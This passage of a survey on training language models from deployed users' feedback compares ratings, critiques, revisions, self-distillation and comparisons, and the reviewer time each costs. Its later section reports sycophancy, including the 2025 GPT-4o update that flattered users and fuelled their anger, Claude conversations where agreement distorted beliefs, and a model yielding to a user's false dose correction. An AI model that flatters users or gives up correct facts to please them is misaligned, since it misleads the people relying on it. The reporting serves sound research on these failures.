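Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built such a classifier for a chatbot that made small talk with crowdworkers. They had crowdworkers rate the chatbot's replies from 1 to 5, then counted a 1 as dissatisfied and 3 or more as satisfied, and dropped the replies rated 2. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier caught 84% of the dissatisfied cases, and 84% of the cases it flagged were correct. A hand-written list of typical complaints was correct in 91% of the cases it flagged but caught only 27% of the dissatisfied ones. The researchers also tried flagging the moments when the chatbot was unsure what to say, but this caught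 most mistakes only when it flagged nearly everything. The classifier might do worse in ordinary use, because the replies rated 2 were probably the hardest to classify.

A reply that satisfies the user isn't necessarily worth imitating. The researchers tested the chatbot by showing it 20 possible replies and having it pick the one a person had actually given, and it was right 44.7% of the time. When they also trained it on about 32,000 of its own replies that the classifier had approved, its accuracy fell to 40.4%.

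Like a rating, a label leaves out the reason for the verdict, and some messages don't fit any label. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*.

### What the lost words are worth in theory

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, calculate how much harder a problem becomes when the learner gets only a score. In their example, the learner must find a solution with L steps and S options for each step, like opening a combination lock. It gets feedback after submitting a complete attempt. The last column below is for a lock with five wheels and ten digits on each, ignoring constant factors.

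| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows with | Five wheels, ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

A learner who hears only "wrong" may have to try a lock's combinations one by one. If the feedback names the first wrong wheel, the learner can solve one wheel at a time. The researchers measure difficulty with the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the longest series of attempts in which the feedback so far can still leave the learner unsure how good the next attempt will be.

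Their general results rest on three assumptions. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the task, one of them true, and can compute the reward each hypothesis would give any response. It can also check whether a comment fits a hypothesis. The comments are unbiased, meaning that on average no false hypothesis fits them better than the true one. If the transfer eluder dimension is finite, the average reward of the researchers' algorithm approaches the best possible, even without access to the actual rewards.

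They also prove that learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards, under the further condition that the comments let the learner tell apart any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. A user who asks for a shorter leaflet summary without noticing the missing warning breaks this condition, because the request fits equally well whether or not the warning matters.

The theory describes a learner that can refer back to its past attempts and the comments on them. It doesn't cover training that changes a model's weights, so it can't show which training method makes the best use of the comments.

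### Predicting the feedback

When Hancock and colleagues' classifier detected an unhappy user, the chatbot apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?" The researchers then trained the chatbot to predict the user's answer from the conversation before the failed reply. The chatbot used the same network for this task as for choosing replies, so learning one could improve the other. The researchers called it the self-feeding chatbot because it collected its own training examples as it talked.

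In a sample of 200 answers, 53% were replies that the chatbot could have used word for word, such as "my favorite food is pizza". The rest put a suggestion inside a longer sentence, gave an instruction or listed several options. The researchers used all of them without cleaning. They also trained the chatbot to predict messages written by satisfied users, since in small talk a person's message is a good example of what to say. The table shows how often the chatbot picked the right reply from 20 options.

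| Data added to human conversations | With 20,000 human examples | With 131,000 human examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| 60,000 answers to the chatbot's question | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

The answers helped most when the chatbot had few other training examples. On average, 20,000 answers improved it about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users, probably because each answer addressed a mistake the chatbot had just made. Real people wrote all of this feedback, but the test measured how well the chatbot matched human replies, not how much people enjoyed talking to it. Most of the answers contained a usable reply, so the experiment is also weak evidence about whether a chatbot benefits from learning to predict complaints such as "That's wrong", which don't contain one.

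Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict critiques written by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. They combined this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers. A model that solves one puzzle in a hundred can learn little from rewards, because its 99 failures all get the same score, but each failure can get its own critique. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles, the model solved 88.0% after the combined training and 37.3% after reinforcement learning alone. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the difference was smaller, 56.7% against 52.6%.

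Training a model only to predict feedback may harm its performance. Luo and colleagues trained a model only to write critiques, using short, general comments from GPT-5-nano. Its average score on five maths tests fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They note that the same method can work well with detailed, high-quality critiques.

### Training on revisions

A model can often use a complaint to fix its response. To make training data this way, a developer shows the model the request, its response and the feedback, and has it write a revision. The developer then trains the model to give the revised version in answer to the original request, so that later users don't have to make the same complaint.

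The developer can train the model to imitate the revision. According to Song and colleagues, Scheurer and colleagues did this in 2023, using only revisions that were better than the originals. The developer can also treat the original and the revision as a preference pair and train with DPO, which also teaches the model what to avoid. Jin and colleagues found that DPO worked better than imitation in their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI).

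For RLHI, researchers took the WildChat messages that GPT-4o had classed as containing feedback and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revise the responses. They had first replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones by Llama because they didn't want to train on ChatGPT's text. As a result, the users' feedback was about replies that were no longer in the conversation. For example, a complaint that a summary left out a dose might now follow a summary that includes it.

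A reward model then removed revisions that scored lower than the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without this filtering, the trained model improved by only about 3 points on each of two groups of tests.

To measure how much the feedback contributed, the researchers also trained a model on new responses written without it. In the first test below, OpenAI's o3 played the user and compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a general test in which GPT-4 Turbo judges responses, and its scores here are adjusted for length.

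| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's replies | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Revisions guided by feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the rewriting and filtering. The users' words account for 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained on the first test and half a point of the 14.3 gained on AlpacaEval 2.0. Ten people compared 50 pairs of replies each and preferred the feedback-trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of rewriting.

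The researchers also applied RLHI to reasoning, where they had no conversations with real users. They took 10,000 wrong maths solutions in which people had already marked the faulty steps, and simulated a user who wrote messages such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users always knew where the mistake was. The comparison also lacks a model trained on rewrites made without feedback, and such rewrites accounted for most of the gain in the other experiment.

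Song and colleagues trained on revisions with reinforcement learning, scoring each revision by its reward minus the average reward of the model's first attempts. Suppose a model solves a puzzle on 20% of its first attempts but always solves it after reading a critique. Each revision then scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which strongly trains the model to answer that way on its first attempt. Subtracting the average reward of the revisions instead would give each a score of 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing.

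They compared this method with ordinary multi-turn training, which shows the model the critique and rewards both its first and second attempts. The table gives accuracy on the first attempt, before any feedback.

| Training | Knights and Knaves | Binary Matrix | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 0.1% | 37.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without critiques | 37.3% | 12.5% | 52.6% |
| Ordinary multi-turn training | 35.2% | 95.0% | 52.3% |
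| Training on revisions | 80.2% | 97.6% | 54.8% |

Ordinary multi-turn training improved first attempts, but on most tasks it improved them no more than training without critiques did. Binary Matrix, another reasoning puzzle, was a clear exception. In ordinary multi-turn training, a model can earn more reward just by getting better at using the critique, which doesn't help a user who wants a good first answer.

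The content of the critiques mattered too. When the researchers replaced each one with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, training on revisions worked less well. But all the critiques came from a model nearly 30 times the size of the one being trained, so some of the gain may come from learning from a stronger model. Ordinary users might not provide the same help.

### Conditioning the response on the feedback

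Training on revisions works only if the model can fix the fault. Luo and colleagues instead use the original responses, good and bad. They put the feedback in front of the request and train the model to write the response that received it. After training, a user can put a favourable comment in front of a request, and the model should write a response that would receive that comment. The researchers call the result a feedback-conditional policy.

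In the ideal case, the trained model chooses responses according to

P(response | request, comment) ∝ P₀(response | request) × P(comment | request, response)

where P₀ is the starting model and ∝ means "is proportional to". To take invented numbers, suppose the starting model writes only two summaries of the leaflet, one without the maximum dose 80% of the time and one with it 20% of the time. Readers call the incomplete summary "complete" in 10% of cases and the other in 60%. Multiplying gives 0.08 and 0.12, so a model asked for a "complete" summary would include the dose 60% of the time. But if readers often miss the omission and call the incomplete summary "complete" half the time, the products are 0.40 and 0.12, and the dose appears in only 23% of summaries.

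The model learned to follow the comments. It scored 63.8% on MATH500 before training. After training, it scored 68.5% with a favourable comment in front of the question and 17.1% with a harsh one. Its average on five maths tests rose only from 27.0% to 28.8%, while a model trained to imitate correct answers reached 30.4%.

The researchers then trained the model in rounds. In each round, the model wrote new responses conditioned on favourable comments, GPT-5-nano commented on them, and the model trained on the results. This raised the average to 38.7%. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers scoring above the average for the same question, reached 38.4% using scores from GPT-5-nano.

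Comments worked about as well as scores here, although the method still relied partly on scores. The researchers selected one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem for the first stage, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments were favourable.

The feedback in these experiments was simulated. GPT-5-nano imitated both the vague remarks of ordinary users and the more precise comments of a professional reviewer. With the same settings, the trained model averaged 32.8% after training on the user-style remarks and 35.3% after training on the reviewer-style comments. Vague remarks still helped, but real users are probably less consistent than GPT-5-nano's imitations.

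When the favourable comments included praise for being concise, the model's answers became shorter over successive rounds and training became unstable. The researchers had to remove these comments, even though requests for shorter answers are common in real conversations.

### Self-distillation

A feedback-conditional policy links a comment to a whole response. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use self-distillation to find which words the comment affects. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and gives every possible next token a probability. The researchers calculate the probability of each token in the original response twice. The first time, the model sees the conversation up to the request. The second time, it also sees the user's follow-up, with an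 instruction to use this "future user message" as a guide. The training signal for token i is the difference between the logarithms:

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here π is the model's probability, x is the conversation up to the request, o is the follow-up, y_i is the token and y_<i are the tokens before it. Training makes a token more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if A_i is negative, and the effect grows with the size of A_i. The developer doesn't need a reward model or a second response.

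In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user writes "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation, which uses natural logarithms.

| Token | Without the follow-up | With the follow-up | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
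| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, where the response continued when it should have stopped. After "YES, water", the rest of the sentence is easy to predict with or without the complaint, so those tokens receive little penalty. Training makes the comma less likely after "YES", so the response is more likely to end there. A thumbs down would have penalized the whole response, including the "YES".

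If the follow-up is unrelated to the response, the values should be close to zero. The researchers found this pattern when a user asked for an email and then asked what 27 times 4 is. Omissions are harder to handle, because a missing warning has no tokens to adjust. The complaint about the maximum dose can only make the model less likely to write what it wrote in place of the warning.

The formula also treats a personal preference as if it pointed out a fault, so one person's request for a vegan recipe makes the model less likely to suggest meat dishes to all users. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could also steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, because the method doesn't distinguish honest from hostile feedback.

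The researchers offer a theoretical justification that assumes idealised users and models. Under these assumptions, the average total of the A_i values equals the user's hidden reward for the response minus a normalising term. This term depends on the response, whereas the corresponding term in DPO is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels. If the reward were the same whatever the user wrote next, the term would cancel the reward and leave no training signal. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments rather than from the theory.

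The main experiment used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the roughly 3% of WildChat that showed signs of feedback. In these conversations, real users wrote about 50,000 follow-ups to replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. For comparison, the researchers also trained the larger of two Qwen3 models on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

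| Test | Qwen3-8B before | With feedback-rich chats | With random chats | Qwen3-4B before | With feedback-rich chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Arena Hard v2, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

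Qwen3-8B improved on every test after training on the feedback-rich conversations. Random conversations helped less and slightly lowered its score in maths and coding. Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval 2.0 but got worse at maths and coding. Two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models gained about a point on AlpacaEval 2.0.

These gains didn't come from copying GPT's replies. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies in the logs, its AlpacaEval 2.0 score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Real people supplied the feedback, but LLM judges scored the responses on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, so it isn't clear that people would notice the improvement.

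Kleine Buening and colleagues also used self-distillation to adapt a model to one user, this time a simulated one. Qwen3-8B played a user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners, and it also judged the results. After 50 exchanges, it chose the adapted Qwen3-4B's answers over the original's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. A real person would be less consistent, and would want correct answers as well as a pleasant style.

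### Testing the methods side by side

In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 maths problems with several methods and averaged its scores on eight maths, science and general reasoning tests. GRPO, which used only right-or-wrong rewards, scored 39.6%. This was higher than the scores for predicting the feedback, as Song and colleagues had done (39.1%), and for an earlier version of self-distillation that was not designed for user conversations (38.8%).

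Their own method scored 46.3%. It uses feedback from a simulated reviewer only when every attempt at a problem has failed, and it learns from the new attempts only if a checker confirms that at least one is correct. The researchers ran the competing methods themselves and may not have found the best settings for each. Testing on maths also favours GRPO and their own method, because software can check a maths answer but not a leaflet summary.

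## Which format teaches the model more per hour of human time

The reviewer in MulFeRL was a simulation, so its feedback took up nobody's time. When people give the feedback, a developer also needs to know how much the model improves for each hour they spend:

gain per reviewer-hour = (score with the feedback − score after the same training without it) / (number of judgements × seconds per judgement / 3,600)

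Suppose 1,000 written critiques, at three minutes each, raise the share of acceptable leaflet summaries from 60% to 70%. They take 50 hours, so the gain is 0.2 percentage points per hour. If 1,000 comparisons, at one minute each, raise the share from 60% to 66%, they take about 17 hours and the gain is 0.36 percentage points per hour, even though the critiques produce the better model.

The score without feedback matters as much as the timing. Most of the improvement in Jin and colleagues' experiment came from rewriting and filtering, so a developer who credited all of it to users' feedback would badly overestimate its value.

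### Several kinds of feedback on the same replies

Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, built the FITS dataset by asking for several kinds of feedback on every reply. Crowdworkers chatted with bots that could search the internet, on tasks such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas. After each reply, the worker said whether it was satisfactory and, if not, described the problem in free text and said which part of the system had failed. If the search query was poor, they wrote a better one. If the bot had overlooked a useful search result, they picked out the relevant passage. For any other fault, they wrote a better reply. The conversation then continued from the correction, so that a weak bot didn't get stuck. FITS contains more than 14,000 dialogues.

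The researchers trained two bots of about 3 billion parameters each, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different kinds of feedback. People then talked to the trained bots and marked each reply as good or not. In the table, "component corrections" are the improved search queries and the selected passages. Labels appear twice because the researchers used them both to choose among finished replies and to steer the bot's choice of each word.

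| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2: good replies | SeeKeR: good replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free text | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good-or-bad labels, choosing among replies | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good-or-bad labels, steering each word | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies written by workers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Component corrections | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Component corrections and labels | 47.0% | 59.1% |

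Component corrections beat every other single kind of feedback on both bots, and combining them with labels worked best. The ranking of the other formats is less certain. BlenderBot 2 learned more from workers' replies than from labels, but SeeKeR learned less. For labels alone, the choice of training method made a difference of almost two points, about as much as some of the gaps between formats. Free text may have done poorly because the bots only learned to predict it, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a better method could get more out of it.

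Component corrections may also lose their lead on new subjects. On tasks that were not in the training data, the researchers measured how many words the bots' replies shared with reference replies. BlenderBot 2 scored 15.3 without feedback, 15.4 with component corrections, 16.8 with free text and 17.6 with labels. SeeKeR started at 20.8, and no feedback from the first round of collection raised its score by more than 0.1. Word overlap is a crude measure, though, and the bots' earlier gains were smaller by this measure than in people's judgement.

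FITS doesn't report how long each kind of feedback took, so we can only calculate a break-even point. Component corrections raised BlenderBot 2's score by 8.8 points and the better use of labels raised it by 4.6, so corrections gained 1.9 times as much. For SeeKeR, the ratio was 1.2. Labels would therefore teach the bot more per hour if asking for corrections made sessions more than 1.9 times as long for BlenderBot 2, or more than 1.2 times as long for SeeKeR. Workers found fault with about half of the replies in the first round of training data, and each of these needed a new query, a passage or a new reply, so it wouldn't take much extra work per fault to make a session 20% longer.

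Hours spent on one model can also benefit the next. The 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 trained on component corrections that workers had given to the small bots. People marked 64.8% of its replies as good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B, a language model of the same size that was given only a few examples. BlenderBot 3 had also trained on other dialogue data, so the corrections don't account for the whole difference.

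Marking a fault without fixing it is an easier way to show where it lies. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) studied people working on English-to-German translations of TED talks. Marking errors took them significantly less effort than correcting the translations, and the researchers could still use the marked data to improve a translation model. However, reviewers can't mark something the output leaves out, such as a warning.

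Detailed feedback adds little computing time, so most of the extra time it requires is people's. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) reports that training with three reward models instead of one took only about 1% longer.

### Written feedback and comparisons

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reports both results and timings. The researchers hired 31 experienced annotators through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, to work on summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, an annotator compared two summaries, wrote feedback on the biggest fault in a third one, and wrote an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens. The feedback concerned coverage in 77% of cases, the same kind of fault as the leaflet's missing warning.

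The researchers gave the written feedback to FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. FeedME wrote five revisions of each summary and rated how well each one incorporated the feedback. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the highest-rated revision. They used the comparisons to train a reward model, which chose the best of 64 summaries by FeedME. A third system combined the two methods, using the reward model to choose among 64 summaries by the GPT-3 trained on revisions.

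On a separate set of posts, annotators took an average of 61.5 seconds to make a comparison, 182.5 seconds to write feedback and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. Written feedback therefore took about three times as long as a comparison. The real ratio may be higher, because the researchers excluded times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes, which probably removed some quick comparisons and some slow feedback. The average piece of feedback was only about 20 tokens long, so annotators must have spent most of the three minutes reading and thinking. Writing an ideal summary took only 7% longer than criticising a bad one, but the gap would probably be much wider for a long report or a computer program.

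Multiplying these times by 5,000 gives the reviewer-hours in the table. The last column shows how often people preferred each system's summaries to human-written ones, with ties counting as half.

| Human input | Reviewer-hours | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Written feedback | 254 | 36.0% |
| Ideal summaries | 272 | 35.4% |
| Comparisons | 85 | 45.1% |
| Written feedback and comparisons | 339 | 50.8% |

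Comparisons produced a better result than written feedback in a third of the time. Because the researchers also tested the combined system, one can calculate what each format adds to the other:

comparisons added to written feedback: (50.8 − 36.0) / 85 hours ≈ 0.17 points per hour

written feedback added to comparisons: (50.8 − 45.1) / 254 hours ≈ 0.02 points per hour

By this measure, an hour of comparisons taught the model nearly eight times as much as an hour of written feedback. The win rates have standard errors of almost two points, so the ratio could easily be three or fifteen, but comparisons remain ahead within any reasonable margin of error.

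That advantage depends partly on extra computing. The reward model picks from 64 summaries, so the system has to write 64 for every one a user sees, while the model trained only on written feedback writes one. Scheurer and colleagues used this selection method because it often performs about as well as reinforcement learning, which they didn't test here. Reinforcement learning would move the extra computing from each request to training.

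Some of each gain also needed no human feedback. In another round of judging, people preferred FeedME's summaries to human ones 22.5% of the time. GPT-3 scored 27.3% after training on FeedME's unrevised summaries and 31.3% after training on the revisions, so more than half of the improvement over FeedME came from training that used no human judgements. The gain from comparisons has a similar problem. When the researchers tested ways of choosing among revisions, people preferred the reward model's choice to a random one 63.3% of the time, and the longest revision to a random one 65.0% of the time. A fair calculation would subtract the gain from choosing the longest of 64 summaries, but the researchers didn't report it.

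How much the model learns per hour also depends on the amount of feedback. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, a later paper that also covers computer programs, describes training on revisions as needing only a small amount of human writing. But with 100 pieces of feedback on summaries, which took about five hours, the trained GPT-3 did worse than FeedME. Comparisons also taught little at first. The reward model predicted people's choices 53.4% of the time after 100 comparisons, 67.2% after 1,000 and 73.4% after 5,000. The 254 hours spent on written feedback could have produced almost 15,000 more comparisons, but these would probably have taught the reward model less per hour than the first 5,000 did.

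It also matters who makes the comparisons and what they compare. A reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons from the researchers' own annotators predicted those annotators' choices better than the same kind of model trained on 90,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. The latter predicted the annotators' choices 68.6% of the time.

### Learning one person's preferences

The balance can be different when the aim is to predict one person's judgements. In Blair and colleagues' study of respectful behaviour, conversation improved on guessing by about 1 point per minute of the participant's time, and labelling by about 1.3. Labelling was therefore slightly more efficient, but it produced less accurate predictions. In their driving study, labelling was both more efficient and more accurate.

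In Li, Tamkin and colleagues' experiment with online articles, interviews worked better than labelling. An interviewer can ask directly about a preference that might take many labelled articles to reveal. Such an answer is less useful for training a reward model for the general public, which also requires data on how many other people share the preference.

### Does the content of real complaints help?

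Users write harvested feedback for their own purposes, so reviewers only have to check it. If it improves the model, it does so with very little reviewer time. Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints adds anything beyond the fact that they complained.

The researchers took requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat where the user had complained about the reply, and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of new reply, one when given only the original request and the other when also given the old reply and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one kind or the other, using 20,000 conversations each time. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench.

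| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved three of the four MT-Bench scores and lowered all four WildBench scores. Vicuna scored 26.0 on WildBench before any training, and training it on replies that used the complaints brought it below that score. The researchers suggest that WildBench questions already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

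Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini kept some of the old reply's structure and faults. It had to read that reply to use the complaint, and the reply often came from a much weaker model. The replies based only on the request were written without the old reply. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the complaint from that of the old reply.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this problem in 2026 by having a model revise the same faulty reply with and without the feedback. Besides the planted faults, they used 1,000 real complaints that a model had classed as relevant to every user. Gemini-3-Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions. Gemini-3.1-Pro then judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint and, in a separate test, chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

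| Result on real complaints | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Revision with feedback addressed the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Revision without feedback addressed the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Judge preferred the revision with feedback | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision without feedback | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge preferred the revision with feedback when only that one had addressed the complaint | 34.0% | 54.0% |

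The researchers conclude that feedback works but that LLM judges fail to detect the improvement. They think this is why earlier studies, including Liu and colleagues', found so little benefit.

### How well the reply holds up

The gap between 89% and 70% was almost inevitable. A revision counted as a success if it made the change the user asked for, and only one of the two revisions came from a model that had seen the user's complaint. If a user writes "shorter, please", a model that doesn't see the message can only guess that it should shorten the reply. The gap would appear even if the shorter reply left out important information, such as the maximum dose of a medicine.

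The verdicts on whether a revision had addressed the complaint were also unreliable. Their agreement with human annotations, measured by kappa, was 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for 63 real examples. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat the measure as an approximation for real complaints. The low agreement matters most for the last row of the table, which covers only cases where the judge had passed one revision and failed the other. If many of those verdicts were wrong, some of the judge's apparent mistakes were reasonable choices.

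The judge also lacked information when it chose between revisions. If a user's complaint reveals a wish that the original request didn't mention, a judge that hasn't read the complaint has no reason to reward the revision that meets it. Liu and colleagues had measured this effect with a reward model. On the LMSYS data, it preferred the reply that used the complaint 19% of the time when it saw only the original request, and 48% when it saw the complaint too. Showing it the complaint removed much of the apparent bias against feedback, but it still didn't rate those replies better than the others.

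The planted faults provide stronger evidence that LLM judges miss real errors, because the researchers knew what was wrong. In 205 cases, Gemini-3-Flash fixed the fault when it revised with the feedback but not when it revised without it. The judge preferred the corrected response in 54.6% of these cases, preferred the faulty one in 39.0%, and called the rest ties. When it compared the original responses with the deliberately damaged versions, it picked the original at least 96.6% of the time. The judge could usually spot a fault when nothing else differed, but was much less reliable when both responses had also gone through a general revision. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which may have led it to overlook the faults.

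The judge did better on Qwen3-8B's revisions, choosing the corrected response in 80.8% of 574 such cases. The researchers think a judge struggles with problems that a model of similar ability can't fix unaided. When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, it was right only 67.6% of the time. One passage in the paper gives this smaller model's success rate on the planted faults as 80.8% with feedback and 49.2% without. Both figures are higher than those reported elsewhere in the paper, but feedback adds more than 30 points either way.

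These results don't fully explain what Liu and colleagues found after training. GPT-4 scored answers to new questions, not revisions of a reply that someone had complained about. It also gave most of the models trained with complaints higher scores on MT-Bench. WildBench's harder questions may be harder to judge, but Mistral's drop from 51.7 to 31.8 on that benchmark seems too large to result from a judge overlooking improvements.

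Results from Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the problem also occurs with human judges. Revised summaries addressed the annotator's main criticism 49.6% of the time when FeedME was given the feedback and 30.8% when it wasn't, a difference of 19 points. When people ranked the summaries for overall quality, they preferred the revisions to the originals 63.9% of the time with feedback and 59.4% without, a difference of only 4.5 points that could be due to chance. Fixing the fault a reviewer criticised may improve the whole response less than a count of fixed faults implies.

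Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, although they expect their findings to apply to training. They also had no human judgements of which revisions were better, because their annotators found the responses too long and the subjects too varied to compare reliably.

The users who complained would be better judges. Researchers could show them both revisions in random order, without saying which one had used their feedback, and ask which they would rather have received. To test whether other people benefit, the researchers could train one model on each set of revisions and have other people compare the models' answers to new requests. If they also recorded how long people spent giving feedback, and repeated the test with comparisons as the feedback, they could calculate each format's gain per hour.

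## How models and reviewers distort the feedback

The users who complained about a response may be the best judges of whether a revision helped them, but people also tend to like a model that agrees with them. If reviewers reward a model for flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of truth or usefulness, training on their judgements makes the model more sycophantic.

### Flattery and agreement

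In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

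A hypothetical example shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up/down ratings average 0.5 and 0.9. If the user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. It suspects that other parts of the update, such as changes to how the model used memory, also played a role, but its account doesn't measure how much each part contributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes most earlier research evidence as observational, so it is also often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both make models more sycophantic.

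OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had added to training, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Developers should therefore be suspicious when approval rises but accuracy doesn't, or when careful testers are uneasy about a model that users like.

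OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let poor behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. It admitted in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, and a user's satisfaction after a month is hard to trace back to one reply.

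More recent data from another company suggests that the problem isn't limited to one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions. Among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. Sycophantic agreement was the most common cause of risk to users' beliefs. Even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

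The comparison doesn't prove that users were rewarding flattery. The researchers point out that some people may want to defer to the model. The risk varied by subject, from about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle to under 1% of those about software. People may also press thumbs up more often for some subjects than others, so a developer who repeats the analysis should compare conversations on the same subject.

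Thumbs ratings also come too early to capture regret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found users who had sent messages drafted by Claude and later felt the words weren't their own. A developer could ask users a week later whether they still think the advice was good, but many won't answer.

Another problem with follow-up messages is that users sometimes correct a model that was right. Suppose a leaflet allows eight tablets a day, the model's summary says so, and the user replies, "No, it's twelve." If the model changes its answer to twelve and the developer trains on the revision, the model learns a dangerous error and a habit of giving in to users. Someone has to check factual corrections against the leaflet before they enter the training data, which takes up some of the time saved by using follow-up messages as feedback.

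A simple test for sycophancy is to ask the model the same factual question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions. If the answer changes to match the opinion, the model is being sycophantic. The developer has to write the questions but doesn't need reviewers to judge the answers.

### Should the person who asked also judge?

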